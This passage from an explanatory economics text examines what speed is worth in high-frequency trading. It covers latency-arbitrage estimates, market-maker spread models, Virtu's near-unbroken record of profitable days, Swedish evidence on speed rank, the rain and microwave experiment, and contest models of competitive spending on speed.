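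A third dispute concerns the length of the time window. FIA EPTA considers 50 microseconds long enough, since a longer window may include people responding to newer information from elsewhere. But a shorter window misses races between firms with less advanced equipment. The table shows how much the choice matters. FIA EPTA's calculations also remove a quarter of trading volume to allow for closing auctions.

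| Rule for counting a race | Cost in basis points of all trading | Value in Britain per year |
|---|---|---|
| FIA EPTA: 50 microseconds, with an attempt to cancel | 0.03 | £3.1 million |
| FIA EPTA: main window, with an attempt to cancel | 0.13 | £13.5 million |
| Aquilina and colleagues: 50 microseconds | 0.20 | £29 million |
| Aquilina and colleagues: main window | 0.42 | £61 million |
| Aquilina and colleagues: 3 milliseconds | 0.74 | £106 million |

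The lowest figure is probably too low because it leaves out traders who were too slow even to try to cancel their offers, which are the easiest to snipe. Extending it to the whole world in the same way would still give about $250 million a year.

Two of the association's other objections remain largely unanswered. The first is that the data come from 2015, and the London exchange has since changed its systems. In 2015, the parties to a trade heard about it before the public did, which gave them a head start in some races, but they no longer have this advantage. The second is that some apparent races may be side effects of a large investor sending orders to several exchanges at once. If fast firms see the first of these trades and rush to another exchange, their orders may arrive there alongside the investor's own. The calculation of how many races would occur by chance does not rule this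 out, because it assumes that orders arrive independently.

### Measurements from other markets

Sniping is especially clear in dark pools, trading venues that do not display their orders. Many of them copy their price from the main exchange, and the copy can be slightly out of date. Borrill cites a study of British dark pools in which high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of trades at stale prices. By comparison, Virtu reported a figure of 51 to 52 per cent for all its trades. But the sums are small. Aquilina and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that put the potential profit in British dark pools at about £4.2 million a year.

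Some American figures look much lower than London's. The United States has an official feed that combines the best prices from all its exchanges, and in 2015 and 2016 it ran about a millisecond behind the exchanges' own feeds. According to Borrill, Robert Bartlett and Justin McCrary found that traders gained only $14.4 million from the delay, on $3.7 trillion of trading. That is about 0.04 basis points, a tenth of the London rate. But Bartlett and McCrary counted gains from an out-of-date official price, while the London study counted races on a single exchange, many of them between firms that all had the fastest data available.

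At the other extreme, Budish estimated the whole speed race at tens of billions of dollars a year in a 2023 lecture, apparently including markets other than shares. He gave no calculation, so this figure is much weaker evidence than the estimate for shares. He was still urging other researchers to run the London study's published code on new data.

Ibikunle and colleagues looked for the effects of sniping without estimating its cost. They trained a program on the 2009 Nasdaq data that identify HFT firms, and used it to estimate fast trading in 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023. When opportunities for latency arbitrage increased, fast firms took more standing offers and posted fewer of their own. Spreads were 38 per cent wider where fast firms' taking of offers was one standard deviation higher, and 28 per cent narrower where their posting was one standard deviation higher. Both results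 fit the model of sniping, but fast firms also choose where to trade partly according to the spread, so the researchers trust the direction of these effects more than their exact size.

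## How market makers earn steady profits without forecasting prices far ahead

Some market makers profit almost every day even though they lose money to snipers. They can do this because most of the people who trade with them have no better information than they do. The spread these customers pay has to cover the market maker's losses to better-informed traders.

### Setting the spread

In 1985 the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how a market maker should set its prices when it cannot tell which customers know more than it does. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either £10.10 or £9.90, with equal probability. One trader in ten knows which. The other nine trade for other reasons, such as investing pension contributions, and are as likely to buy as to sell.

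If the share is worth £10.10, 55 of every 100 traders will buy: all ten informed traders and half of the other ninety. If it is worth £9.90, only 45 will. An order to buy therefore raises the chance of the higher value from 50 to 55 per cent, and the share's expected value becomes:

0.55 × £10.10 + 0.45 × £9.90 = £10.01

This is the lowest price at which the market maker can sell without expecting a loss. By the same reasoning, it can pay a seller at most £9.99. At these prices it gains 1p from each of the ninety uninformed traders and loses 9p to each of the ten informed ones. Both sums come to 90p, so it breaks even.

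After selling one share at £10.01, the market maker repeats the calculation and changes its prices to about £10.02 for selling and £10.00 for buying. The new prices allow for what the buyer might have known, although the market maker never finds out what that was. It needs a fair idea of how many of its customers are informed, but it doesn't need to predict whether the price will rise.

A market maker earns a profit if competition lets it charge a little more than these break-even prices, or if it can avoid some of the informed traders. If half of the informed traders are reacting to public news, and the market maker is fast enough to cancel its quotes before their orders arrive, it still collects 90p from the uninformed traders but loses only 45p to the informed ones.

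A faster firm also gets a better place in the queue. In the earlier order book, firm A's lead of seven microseconds let it sell twice as many shares as firm B. Firm A probably gets better customers too. Firm B sells only to buyers who want more than 200 shares, and large buyers are more likely to know something the seller doesn't, or to push the price up by continuing to buy.

### Getting out of a position

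Each trade leaves the market maker owning shares it did not particularly want, or owing shares it has yet to buy. The longer it waits to reverse the trade, the more the price can move. A £10,000 holding in a share with an annual volatility of 20 per cent typically changes in value by about 80p in a second, £6 in a minute and £49 in an hour. Menkveld (2010) found in *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* that half the spread on leading Dutch shares averaged 1.7 basis points, which is £1.70 on £10,000. At that spread, the typical price movement exceeds the market maker's income from the trade after just over four seconds.

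In 1981, Thomas Ho and Hans Stoll analysed how a market maker's holdings should affect its prices. A market maker that dislikes risk and has bought too many shares should lower both its buying and selling prices. If it normally buys at £9.99 and sells at £10.01, it might move to £9.98 and £10.00. The lower selling price attracts buyers and the lower buying price discourages further sellers, so the market maker gives up a penny on each share it sells but reduces its risk sooner.

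A market maker can also hedge by taking an opposite position in something whose price moves the same way. In a letter from its lawyers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, Virtu Financial (2014) described three ways it makes markets. The simplest is to keep quoting the same security until someone trades in the other direction. Virtu may instead hedge with a close substitute, such as index futures for a fund that tracks the index, or with a basket, such as the shares the fund owns. If the risk seems too great, it accepts someone else's price and pays the spread, typically at a loss.

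A fast firm can check several exchanges for a buyer and can hedge with a substitute before the substitute's price changes. If the hedge is one second late, the price has typically moved by 80p on £10,000, nearly half of the £1.70 the firm earns from the spread.

### A market maker in Dutch shares

Menkveld studied one such firm. In April 2007 a new exchange, Chi-X, began competing with Euronext for trading in Dutch shares. Both exchanges' trading records identified brokers only by code, and each exchange used its own codes. Menkveld paired codes from the two exchanges and added up each pair's trades. In one pair, the position under each code moved far from zero, but the two positions offset each other. The codes evidently belonged to a single firm that bought on one exchange and sold on the other.

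Over 200 trading days from September 2007, the firm traded each share about 1,400 times a day and took no more than 1.67 milliseconds to replace a quote. In almost four trades out of five, someone else accepted its standing offer. On 70 per cent of days, it owned none of a given share at the close.

Menkveld split the firm's income into what it earned from the spread and what it gained or lost on its position. If the firm buys at £9.99 when the midpoint between the best prices is £10.00, it earns 1p from the spread. If the midpoint falls to £9.98 before the firm sells, it loses 2p on its position. The averages below are after exchange and clearing fees, and the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

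| Source of income | Average per trade |
|---|---|
| Spread, after fees | +€1.55 |
| Price changes on positions held for less than 5 seconds | +€0.45 |
| Price changes on positions held for longer | −€1.13 |
| Gross profit | +€0.88 |

Prices tended to move against the firm when it held a position for more than a few seconds. The worst losses, 67 cents per trade, came from positions that lasted between a minute and an hour. The losses probably came partly from adverse selection and partly from offering attractive prices to get rid of unwanted shares. The firm lost money on its positions in every share in the sample, but it earned more than that from the spread.

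The 45 cents from very brief positions looks most like a reward for fast information. Some of the spread income depended little on speed. Chi-X paid traders a rebate of 0.2 basis points, or about 31 cents on a trade of average size, when others accepted their standing offers. Euronext charged its busiest brokers as little as half its usual fee of €1.20 per trade.

The gross profit also leaves out the cost of writing the programs and buying the machines. Menkveld suggests much of the profit was a temporary reward for the risk of joining a new exchange. An earlier challenge to Euronext had failed, and nobody could be sure that Chi-X would succeed.

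To compare the profit with the risk, Menkveld calculated a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate of interest divided by the standard deviation of returns. The firm's annual ratio was 9.35, but it fell to 5.88 when he assumed that investors required an extra 6 per cent a year on the capital they put at risk. In the published version of the study, *High frequency trading and the new market makers* (2013), Menkveld stresses how sensitive the result is to this assumption.

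### One losing day in 1,238

When Virtu Financial first applied to sell shares to the public, in March 2014, it reported only one losing day in the 1,238 trading days from 2009 to 2013. Its *Amendment No. 4* (2015) extended the count to 1,485 days, still with one loss. Virtu blamed that loss on "human error", according to International Business Times' *Virtu IPO Puts High-Frequency Trading Back In Public Spotlight*. Fortune's *High-speed trader Virtu Financial eyes $2.6 billion valuation in IPO* (2015) reports that critics saw the record as a sign that fast traders have unfair advantages.

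A day counts as a "losing day" here only if Virtu's adjusted net trading income fell below zero. According to Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), this measure is trading income plus net interest and dividends, minus brokerage, exchange and clearing fees. It excludes staff, data, communications and other costs. In 2013 the measure was $414 million, while net income was $182 million.

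Including those costs would not have changed the record much. Spread evenly over 2013, they came to about $0.94 million a day. Virtu's chart of daily results shows that it earned less than $1 million on only eight days that year, and never less than $0.5 million.

In the first quarter of 2014, Virtu averaged about 3.2 million trades a day, of which about 49.6 per cent were not profitable. In the letter to the SEC, the same percentage refers instead to positions that were "losing or unprofitable", which may include positions that broke even, as when a market maker buys and sells at the same price. For 2014 as a whole, Virtu closed only 49 per cent of its positions at a profit, yet it earned about 33 cents per trade on average. Its profits must therefore depend partly on the size of its gains and losses, or on many trades breaking even.

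A short calculation shows how small an advantage could produce such a record. Suppose a firm makes n independent trades a day, each with an average profit of m and a standard deviation of s. Its expected profit for the day is nm, with a standard deviation of s√n. If n is large, daily profits approximately follow a normal distribution, and the chance of a losing day is:

Φ(−m√n/s)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a point x standard deviations from its mean. A chance of one in 1,238 corresponds to x = −3.15. The square root of 3.2 million is about 1,789, so m/s is 3.15 divided by 1,789, or about 0.0018. If the result of a trade typically varied by $10, an average profit of less than two cents per trade would be enough.

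The Harvard law professor Hal Scott used a similar argument to defend Virtu in a letter to two American senators. According to Scott (2014), a firm that makes ten trades a minute, winning the spread on 52.5 per cent of them and losing it on the rest, would have one losing day in eight years. His figure is somewhat too generous, because the formula gives about one losing day every four and a half years for a trading day of six and a half hours.

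Virtu's trades must tend to go wrong together, differ in size, or both. If they were independent bets of equal size, and Virtu won 50.4 per cent of them, m/s would be 0.008. The average day's profit would then be 14 standard deviations above zero, and a losing day would practically never occur. Trades can go wrong together when, for example, a jump in the S&P 500 makes a market maker's offers in hundreds of shares stale at once. If the trades were correlated but equal in size, Virtu's 3.2 million trades would carry about as much risk, relative to their average profit, as 155,000 independent ones.

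The chart of daily results is a better guide to the usual risk than a single loss, especially one caused by a mistake. In 2013 Virtu earned an average of about $1.65 million a day, with a standard deviation of roughly $0.4 million, so a losing day would have had to fall about four standard deviations below average. The standard deviation may overstate the role of luck, because Virtu's income depends mainly on how much people trade, and some of the variation probably reflects busy and quiet days. These figures don't account for rare disasters, such as a faulty program that keeps trading.

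### How typical is Virtu?

Most high-frequency firms have much less steady results. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) examines 85 HFT firms that traded the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract, at some time between August 2010 and August 2012. It uses confidential records from the American futures regulator that identify every trader in the contract. The median firm had an annual Sharpe ratio of 4.3, about fourteen times that of the S&P 500. The top tenth of firms had ratios above 12.7, and the bottom tenth lost money.

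A firm's Sharpe ratio can be used to estimate how often it has a losing day. Dividing the annual ratio by about 16, the square root of the number of trading days in a year, gives the average daily profit in standard deviations. The table uses this to estimate the share of losing days for the firms discussed so far, assuming normally distributed profits and ignoring interest on capital.

| Trader | Annual Sharpe ratio | Average daily profit, in standard deviations | Implied losing days |
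|---|---|---|---|
| Median HFT firm in the E-mini | 4.3 | 0.27 | 39 in 100 |
| Menkveld's market maker, in an average share | 9.35 | 0.59 | 28 in 100 |
| E-mini firm at the edge of the top tenth | 12.7 | 0.80 | 21 in 100 |
| Virtu, all markets together | about 50 | 3.15 | 1 in 1,238 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the other firms, because their figures cover one contract or one share. In 2014 Virtu made markets in more than 10,000 securities and other instruments across 30 countries. The Sharpe ratio of a group of equally good, independent businesses grows with the square root of their number, so about 135 independent businesses, each as good as the median E-mini firm, would together match Virtu's record. Much of Virtu's steadiness could therefore come from trading in many markets rather than from exceptional skill or speed in any one of them.

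Baron and colleagues found the same pattern that Menkveld had seen in Dutch shares. They classed 28 of the 85 firms as passive, meaning they traded mainly by posting offers for others to accept. Passive firms tended to make money over periods of up to 1,000 market transactions, or roughly 100 seconds, and to lose money over longer ones. They kept their positions small, and the median passive firm ended the day holding only about 0.1 per cent of the number of contracts it had traded.

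High-frequency firms that mainly made markets in the E-mini contract earned less than those that mainly accepted other traders' offers, but they took less risk. The average market-making, or passive, firm took in $12,600 a day, compared with $74,000 for the average aggressive firm, before paying for staff and most of its technology.

Firms that entered the market during the study earned less than established ones and were more likely to leave. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012), an earlier version of the study, gives two possible reasons. Established firms may have learned to trade better, or they may look better only because unprofitable firms had already left. The second possibility, survivorship bias, would make the industry seem more profitable than a new firm should expect. The researchers may have added to this bias by counting only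 firms that traded heavily and on at least ten days a month, which excludes any that failed within their first week.

Luck and selection do not fully explain these steady profits. Among passive firms, one month's returns explained about a third of the variation in the next month's, so some firms were consistently better than others. Virtu lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days, which a firm with no advantage could not have done by luck. But investors saw that record because Virtu had done well enough to go public, so it is a poor guide to what a new firm should expect.

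### What Virtu earns now, and how much of it is due to speed

Virtu's adjusted net trading income was $2.145 billion in 2025, or $8.6 million a day, according to Virtu Financial's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That is almost five times the $435 million it earned in 2014. About 65 per cent of the 2025 income was left after most running costs, but before interest, tax and depreciation.

This growth does not show that speed has become five times as valuable, because Virtu also merged with KCG, another large trading firm, in 2017, and with ITG, which provided trading technology, in 2019. It now sells trading software, analysis of trading costs and help carrying out large orders to more than 2,000 clients. It also trades with customers away from exchanges. Many of its rivals are private companies, including Tower Research and Hudson River Trading, which Financial Advisor's *Flash Boys Help Markets,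 Not Just Themselves, BOE Study Finds* (2015) listed among Virtu's larger competitors. Virtu's accounts are weak evidence of how those firms are doing.

Speed explains only part of what market makers earn. Virtu paid $195 million in brokerage, exchange and clearing fees in 2013, at favourable rates it received because of its size. If those fees had been 20 per cent higher, its profit before tax would have been about a fifth lower at the same trading speed. Investors also pay market makers for being ready to trade when they want to, and for bearing the risk until someone takes the other side. Traders on exchange floors earned spreads for the same service long before it was computerised.

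Menkveld's figures allow a rough estimate of how much speed contributed to earnings. Before losses on positions held longer, the Dutch market maker took in €2.00 per trade, of which 45 cents, or 22 per cent, came from price changes in the first few seconds. Speed probably contributed more than that, because it also helped the firm reach the front of the queue and avoid some losses, but part of the 45 cents may have come from good short-term forecasts. Neither Menkveld's data nor Virtu's accounts show what the same firm would have earned with slower machines, which would be needed for an exact figure.

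## Whether being fast or being faster than rivals earns the money

The most direct way to measure what speed is worth would be to slow one trading firm down and see how much less it earned, but the firm would then both take longer to respond and lose to some rivals it used to beat. If an exchange slowed every firm by the same amount, they would all take longer to respond without changing their order.

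Economists call a firm's speed rank among its rivals its relative latency, and its delay in units of time its absolute latency. Only relative latency matters in a race for a stale quote. If the quickest rival takes 12 microseconds, a firm wins the same prize whether it takes 11 or 1. Absolute latency matters in hedging, because a quicker hedge lowers a market maker's risk however fast its rivals are. Either kind of speed could therefore earn money in principle.

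### Sixteen firms in Sweden

Baron and colleagues, who had earlier studied the E-mini, worked with a fourth author, Björn Hagströmer, on a 2019 study that tried to determine whether traders profit from being fast or from being faster than rivals. (The figures here come from the 2017 working paper.) They obtained records from Sweden's financial regulator of who made each trade in Swedish shares, on every venue, from 2010 to 2014. They studied trading in the shares of 25 large companies by 16 firms that describe themselves as high-frequency traders.

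The records did not include each firm's speed, so the researchers inferred it from pairs of trades. In each pair, someone accepted the firm's standing offer, and less than a second later the firm accepted another trader's offer in the same share on the same exchange. The researchers ranked the time gaps between each firm's paired trades every month, from shortest to longest, and took the gap a thousandth of the way up the ranking as the firm's reaction time. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Many others did not try to keep up. The average across all the firms stayed near 25 milliseconds, and the slowest took half a second or more.

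The researchers then estimated an equation of this form:

daily revenue = a + b × log(reaction time) + c × fastest + d × top five + other factors

Revenue is what a firm received for the shares it sold minus what it paid for those it bought, with any leftover shares valued at the closing price. "Fastest" is 1 for the month's fastest firm and 0 for the rest. "Top five" is 1 for each of the five fastest, including the leader. The other factors include the month, the size of a firm's holdings and how often it accepted other traders' offers. If absolute speed earns the money, b should be negative and c and d close to zero. If rank earns it, b should be close to zero and c and d positive.

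When the equation included only reaction time, a firm one standard deviation slower earned about 14,000 kronor less per day, or $1,800 at the exchange rate of late 2014. Once the researchers added speed rank, the difference fell to about 1,100 kronor, too little to distinguish from zero. Rank still mattered after they added all the other factors. A firm outside the top five earned about 10,900 kronor a day. A place in the top five added 15,500, and being the fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm therefore earned about 51,000 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five.

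A separate estimate for each place shows a fairly steady decline:

| Speed rank in the month | Estimated daily revenue, kronor | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,600 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 38,700 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 34,500 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 25,800 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 1,900 |
| Outside the top five | 9,600 | 1,200 |

These numbers are rough. The leader's advantage over firms outside the top five has a standard error of about 12,000 kronor, and the data show no clear difference between the fifth firm and the slower ones. Still, the second and third firms evidently made good money, which they could not have done if the leader had won every race.

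A simulated market gave a more extreme result. *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies* (2020) describes an artificial exchange with thousands of ordinary traders and a few fast ones that all acted on the same signal from the order book. In controlled experiments, a fast trader's profit depended on how its speed ranked against the others, not on the length of its delay, and only the fastest made money consistently. Real firms probably share the gains more widely because they watch different signals and the leader in one race may be slow in the next.

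The Swedish regression separates rank from absolute speed less cleanly than its headline result suggests. Within any month, reaction times determine the ranking, so the two always move together. The regression therefore tests whether revenue jumps near the top of the ranking or falls smoothly as firms get slower. With so few firms, the estimate is imprecise, and within the usual margin of error the 1,100-kronor effect of absolute speed could be anything from a loss of 13,500 kronor to a gain of 11,400. The result also depends somewhat on how speed is measured. Using each firm's average reaction time instead of its fastest, the effects of rank on revenue were still positive but no longer statistically significant once the other factors were included.

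### More trades, but not clearly better ones

The fastest firms earned more mainly because they traded more. A firm outside the top five traded about 200 million kronor a day in these shares, and the leader about 680 million. Baron and colleagues found no reliable link between speed and revenue per krona traded. Dividing their revenue estimates by their volume estimates gives about 75 kronor per million traded for the leader and about 55 for the slower firms, a difference well within the margin of error. They conclude that the fastest firms reached more of the opportunities but were no better at judging each trade.

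We would expect this if the leaders' advantage came from arriving first and not from better forecasts. But the test is weak, because revenue per krona varied so much between firms. The standard error on the top-five effect was 56 to 93 kronor per million, depending on the version of the equation, while the median firm earned 57. The researchers could therefore have missed much better margins at the leading firms.

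Over shorter periods, the fast firms' trades looked somewhat better. Ten seconds after a slower firm accepted an offer, the price had moved about 4 basis points in that firm's favour. For the top five firms, it had moved about 0.65 basis points more. The top five also kept about half a basis point more when others accepted their offers. On those trades, absolute reaction time had a clear effect even after controlling for rank, which makes sense if a market maker benefits from cancelling and hedging sooner.

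The leader's income was also steadier. Its estimated Sharpe ratio was about 12, compared with 2.3 for a firm outside the top five. Making 3.4 times as many independent trades of the same kind would raise the lower ratio only by a factor of the square root of 3.4, to about 4, so the leader's trades probably also carried less risk, for instance because it could get out of a bad position sooner.

### Two upgrades at the exchange

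None of this proves that speed raises revenue. Profitable firms can afford better machines, and a firm with excellent engineers may have both fast systems and good strategies. To test whether speed itself matters, the researchers studied two occasions, in March 2011 and September 2012, when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections inside its data centre. Economists call such events quasi-experiments because they change conditions for some firms and not others without a researcher assigning the firms to groups.

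Three firms moved up the speed ranking around these upgrades and four moved down. The researchers compared each firm's results in the last full month before the upgrade with those in the second full month after it.

| | Firms that moved up | Firms that moved down |
|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue before, kronor | 9,500 | 31,600 |
| Daily revenue after, kronor | 52,800 | 32,800 |
| Daily trading before, million kronor | 416 | 449 |
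| Daily trading after, million kronor | 537 | 398 |

The firms that moved up gained about 42,000 kronor a day relative to those that moved down. Because the comparison follows the same firms over time, a lasting difference in skill cannot explain the gain. As in the main results, trading volume clearly rose, but the change in revenue per krona was too uncertain to interpret.

But the firms chose whether to buy the new connection. A firm about to launch a new strategy in Stockholm would have had good reason to buy it, and might have earned more even without it. The firms that moved up also started from a low point, so they may partly have been recovering from a bad month. Baron and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which seems right for a sample of seven firms.

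The upgrades are even weaker evidence about the effect of rank. A firm that overtook its rivals had usually become faster in absolute terms too, and either change could have raised its revenue. Comparing these firms with ones that became faster without changing rank would have been most useful, but the researchers left the latter out. On average, the overtaken firms traded less but did not lose revenue.

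### A faster market with the same concentration

Changes over the five years provide better evidence that rank matters. By 2014 the leader reacted about six times as fast as in 2010. The next four firms, whose reaction times averaged more than a millisecond at the start, had nearly caught up with it. The number of firms active on a typical day also rose, from about eight in early 2010 to eleven in late 2014. Revenue should have grown if absolute speed earned money, and the leaders should have lost their advantage if it depended on large gaps between firms.

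Average revenue per firm was 19,700 kronor a day in the first half of 2010 and 16,900 in the second half of 2014, with no clear trend in between. The concentration of revenue among the firms also barely changed. The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' shares of revenue, would be 1 if one firm had all the revenue and 0.1 if ten firms had equal shares. It was 0.35 at the start and 0.34 at the end, about what three equal firms would produce.

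Part of that concentration is due to luck. The researchers averaged daily values of the index, and even equally good firms do better or worse than each other on a given day. The index for trading volume, which depends less on luck, fell from 0.29 to 0.19 in 2013 and then returned to 0.29. But luck cannot explain why the same firms kept doing well. A firm one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average the next month. As in the E-mini, newcomers earned less and were more likely to leave, and in Sweden they were also slower.

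The firms' margins fell from about 100 kronor of revenue per million kronor traded to 44, but their total trading tripled, so their total revenue did not fall.

The regulator's data contain no costs, so what firms spent to be first is unknown. Being first instead of outside the top five was worth about 40,000 kronor a day, or roughly $1.3 million a year. A firm that spent more than that on its lead would have lost money on it, unless the same equipment also earned money in other markets. Baron and colleagues checked the public accounts of five large HFT firms and found no sign that higher revenue went with proportionately higher fixed costs. In 2014 fixed costs were about 18 per cent of trading revenue at Virtu, 23 per cent at KCG and 27 per cent at the Dutch firm Flow Traders. But company-wide accounts do not show what a firm pays to be first in Stockholm, and the five firms that published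 accounts may not be typical.

### When it rained between Chicago and New York

Rain offers a better experiment, because no firm chooses when it falls. In 2011 and 2012 a small group of firms sent prices from Chicago to the exchanges near New York by microwave. In slides for a 2017 Bank of Canada workshop, Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov gave the travel time as 4.5 milliseconds by microwave and 6.5 by the best fibre-optic cable. Heavy rain or snow blocks microwaves, and the firms' systems switch automatically to the cable. While the bad weather lasts, the microwave firms lose their lead over firms that always use the cable.

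Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, found that during these interruptions, share prices near New York took two milliseconds longer to react to futures trades in Chicago, exactly the difference in transmission time between microwave and cable. Adverse selection fell by up to 6.7 per cent and investors' trading costs by up to 5.2 per cent. Market makers evidently offered better prices when nobody had the faster link.

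The working paper *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) uses readings taken every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations along the route, together with trades in 100 popular exchange-traded funds. Its measure of adverse selection is how far the price moved against the trader whose offer was accepted in the 15 seconds after the trade. Precipitation was heavy in about a tenth of the 15-minute periods, and heavy spells lasted 49 minutes on average. The typical gap between buying and selling prices was 1.9 cents a share, so a 5 per cent saving is about a tenth of a cent a share.

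The effect was still there when it rained only in Ohio, which the microwave links cross but where few financial firms work. Rain in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the route, had no effect. These results suggest that rain mattered because it disrupted the links, not because it made traders gloomy or slow.

Like the Swedish upgrades, this experiment cannot by itself separate the effects of absolute and relative speed, because rain both slows the leading firms and takes away their lead. A change in the microwave business helps to separate them. In early 2013 a network operator, McKay Brothers, began selling the latest prices at both ends of the route to any subscriber. Trading costs then fell, and Shkilko and Sokolov found that rain in 2013 and 2014 no longer had a measurable effect. Rain presumably still delayed the microwave signals, but it now delayed many competing firms together.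 This suggests that the earlier losses came from losing the lead rather than from being slower. The evidence would be stronger if the economists had confirmed that later storms delayed signals as much as earlier ones, since firms may have found more reliable links.

The rain study also did not identify traders or measure their profits. It shows that other people's costs fell when the fastest firms lost their lead, so we can infer that those firms earned less from sniping, but not how much less.

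### Evidence from newer and faster markets

Later studies of a microwave link between Frankfurt and London found that a speed advantage does not always make trading more expensive for others. *A Tale of Two Cities* compares German shares that trade in both cities with French shares that trade only in London. After the link opened, fast firms supplied more liquidity in medium-sized German companies in London, but market makers in large companies faced more adverse selection. Rzayev, Ibikunle and Steffen, in *The market quality implications of speed in cross-platform trading*, found that the effect depended on why prices in the two cities had diverged. When the cause was new information, fast trading reduced liquidity but made prices reflect the information sooner.

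In China, congestion at the market open delays order messages on some channels more than on others. Guo and colleagues used these differences as an experiment in 2026 and found that fresher information increased the share of orders that fit their marker of fast trading. This supports the idea that traders act on even small improvements in speed, but does not show whether they earn more by doing so.

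The studies that come closest to measuring the value of a lead are more than a decade out of date. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, examines European index futures from January to August 2025. It describes firms that build simple trading rules into programmable chips and often aim to react in less than a microsecond, while fast firms that rely on software aim for less than ten. Sweden's fastest firm took about 10 microseconds in 2014, although that figure includes some of the exchange's own processing time. The paper measures how much each group traded and how prices moved afterwards, but not what individual firms earned. A lead of a few hundred nanoseconds may be worth as much today as a lead of many microseconds was in Stockholm, but testing that would require revenue records for named firms, which usually only regulators and the firms themselves have.

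## How competition uses up the gains from speed

The fastest firm in Stockholm took in about 40,000 kronor a day more than a firm outside the top five, but it also had to pay for being fastest. Discussions of what speed is worth often mix up three different amounts of money:

- The prize for being first is everything that traders can gain from stale quotes, whichever firm wins it. In British shares it was about £60 million a year.
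- A firm's trading revenue is what it takes in from all its trades. This includes its share of the prize, but also spreads paid by ordinary investors and gains from good forecasts.
- A firm's profit is what remains after it has paid for links, computers, staff and everything else.

If every firm buys a faster link, the prize and the firms' total revenue stay about the same, but their profits fall.

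### Why the prize survives and the profit does not

The earlier model of sniping ignored the cost of speed. Suppose each of the N fast firms pays c per minute for its links, computers and engineers, and any other firm can join the race by paying the same. Each sniper wins one race in N, so new firms keep joining until 1/N of the prize only just covers c. As before, the market maker ends up with the same income as a sniper, and all of the firms' income comes from investors. Budish writes the result as:

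λ_invest × s/2 = N × c

The left side is again what investors pay per minute, and the right side is now what all the fast firms together spend on speed.

In the earlier example, investors paid 4p per minute. If speed costs each firm 0.5p per minute, five firms each take in 0.8p and keep 0.3p. That profit attracts rivals until there are eight firms, each taking in 0.5p and keeping nothing. If the cost of speed then falls to 0.1p, 40 firms end up sharing the same 4p.

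The prize stays at 4p because it depends on how often investors arrive and on how often and how far the price jumps. Neither N nor c appears in the condition that determines the spread. Faster machines shorten the race, but the exchange still has to process one firm's request before the others.

Firms would be better off if they could all agree not to buy speed. Aldridge presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leaves all of them worse off. If all five firms in the example stayed slow, each would win as many races as before and keep the full 0.8p. But if only one bought speed, it would win every race and, as long as the spread did not change, collect 4p per minute for an outlay of 0.5p. A firm that stayed slow while the others were fast would win nothing.

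Not all real firms break even. Virtu kept 44 per cent of its trading income as net income in 2013. The model assumes that every firm pays the same for speed and that anyone can join, but a firm that pays less for the same speed than the last firm to join keeps the difference. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) reports a remark by the head of a large trading firm that seven firms were in the "lead lap" of the race in American shares. The American part of the worldwide estimate for 2018 is about $2.8 billion. If seven firms shared all of it and broke even, each would have to spend about $400 million a year on speed. Virtu spent only $232 million of its 2013 trading income on all its other costs in every market. Either the leading firms keep a good part of the prize, or the estimate is too high.

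### A contest for $75 million

In the entry model, the cost of speed is fixed and the number of firms varies. When a few firms lead the market, it may be more realistic to fix the number of firms and let each decide how much to spend. Suppose six equally capable firms compete for the $75 million a year that economists estimated could be earned by racing to trade on price gaps between S&P 500 futures and the SPY fund.

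The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model in which spending works like buying lottery tickets. A firm that pays for a fifth of all the spending has a one in five chance of winning, or wins a fifth of the prize. If the other five firms each spend x million dollars, a firm that spends y expects a profit, in millions, of:

75 × y/(y + 5x) − y

The firm increases its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when 75 × 5x/(y + 5x)² = 1. The firms are alike, so y equals x, and each spends $10.4 million. Each expects to win $12.5 million, a sixth of the prize, which leaves about $2.1 million after its spending. When n equal firms compete for a prize V, each spends V(n − 1)/n² and expects to keep V/n².

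| Equal firms in a Tullock contest for $75 million | Spending per firm | Profit per firm | Share of the prize spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $18.8 million | $18.8 million | 50% |
| 6 | $10.4 million | $2.1 million | 83% |
| 20 | $3.6 million | $0.2 million | 95% |

An all-pay auction is a harsher contest, in which the firm that spends most wins everything and the losers do not get their money back. No firm can spend a predictable amount, because a rival could then win by spending a dollar more. In the equilibrium for six equal firms, each varies its spending unpredictably, spending less than $2.3 million half the time but $12.5 million on average. Together they spend an average of $75 million, which equals the value of the prize, so each firm's expected profit is zero.

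A leader with a cost advantage can expect a profit even in an all-pay auction. Suppose one firm already owns a row of radio towers, so it can reach any given speed for $8 million less than its rivals. No rival will spend more than the $75 million prize, so the leader can guarantee a win by spending $67 million to buy the same speed. In equilibrium, it expects a profit of $8 million and its rivals expect nothing. The leader's expected profit depends only on its advantage over the runner-up, however far behind the other four firms are. If a second firm had equally good towers, neither would expect a profit.

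A single race on an exchange is close to an all-pay auction, because the first message takes the whole prize. But firms decide how much to spend long before they know which races they will run, and the fastest firm does not win them all. The second and third firms in Sweden earned good money, which fits a Tullock contest better than an all-pay auction. The same few firms also took most of the revenue there for years, which suggests that the firms were not equal.

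### Shorter opportunities, same profit

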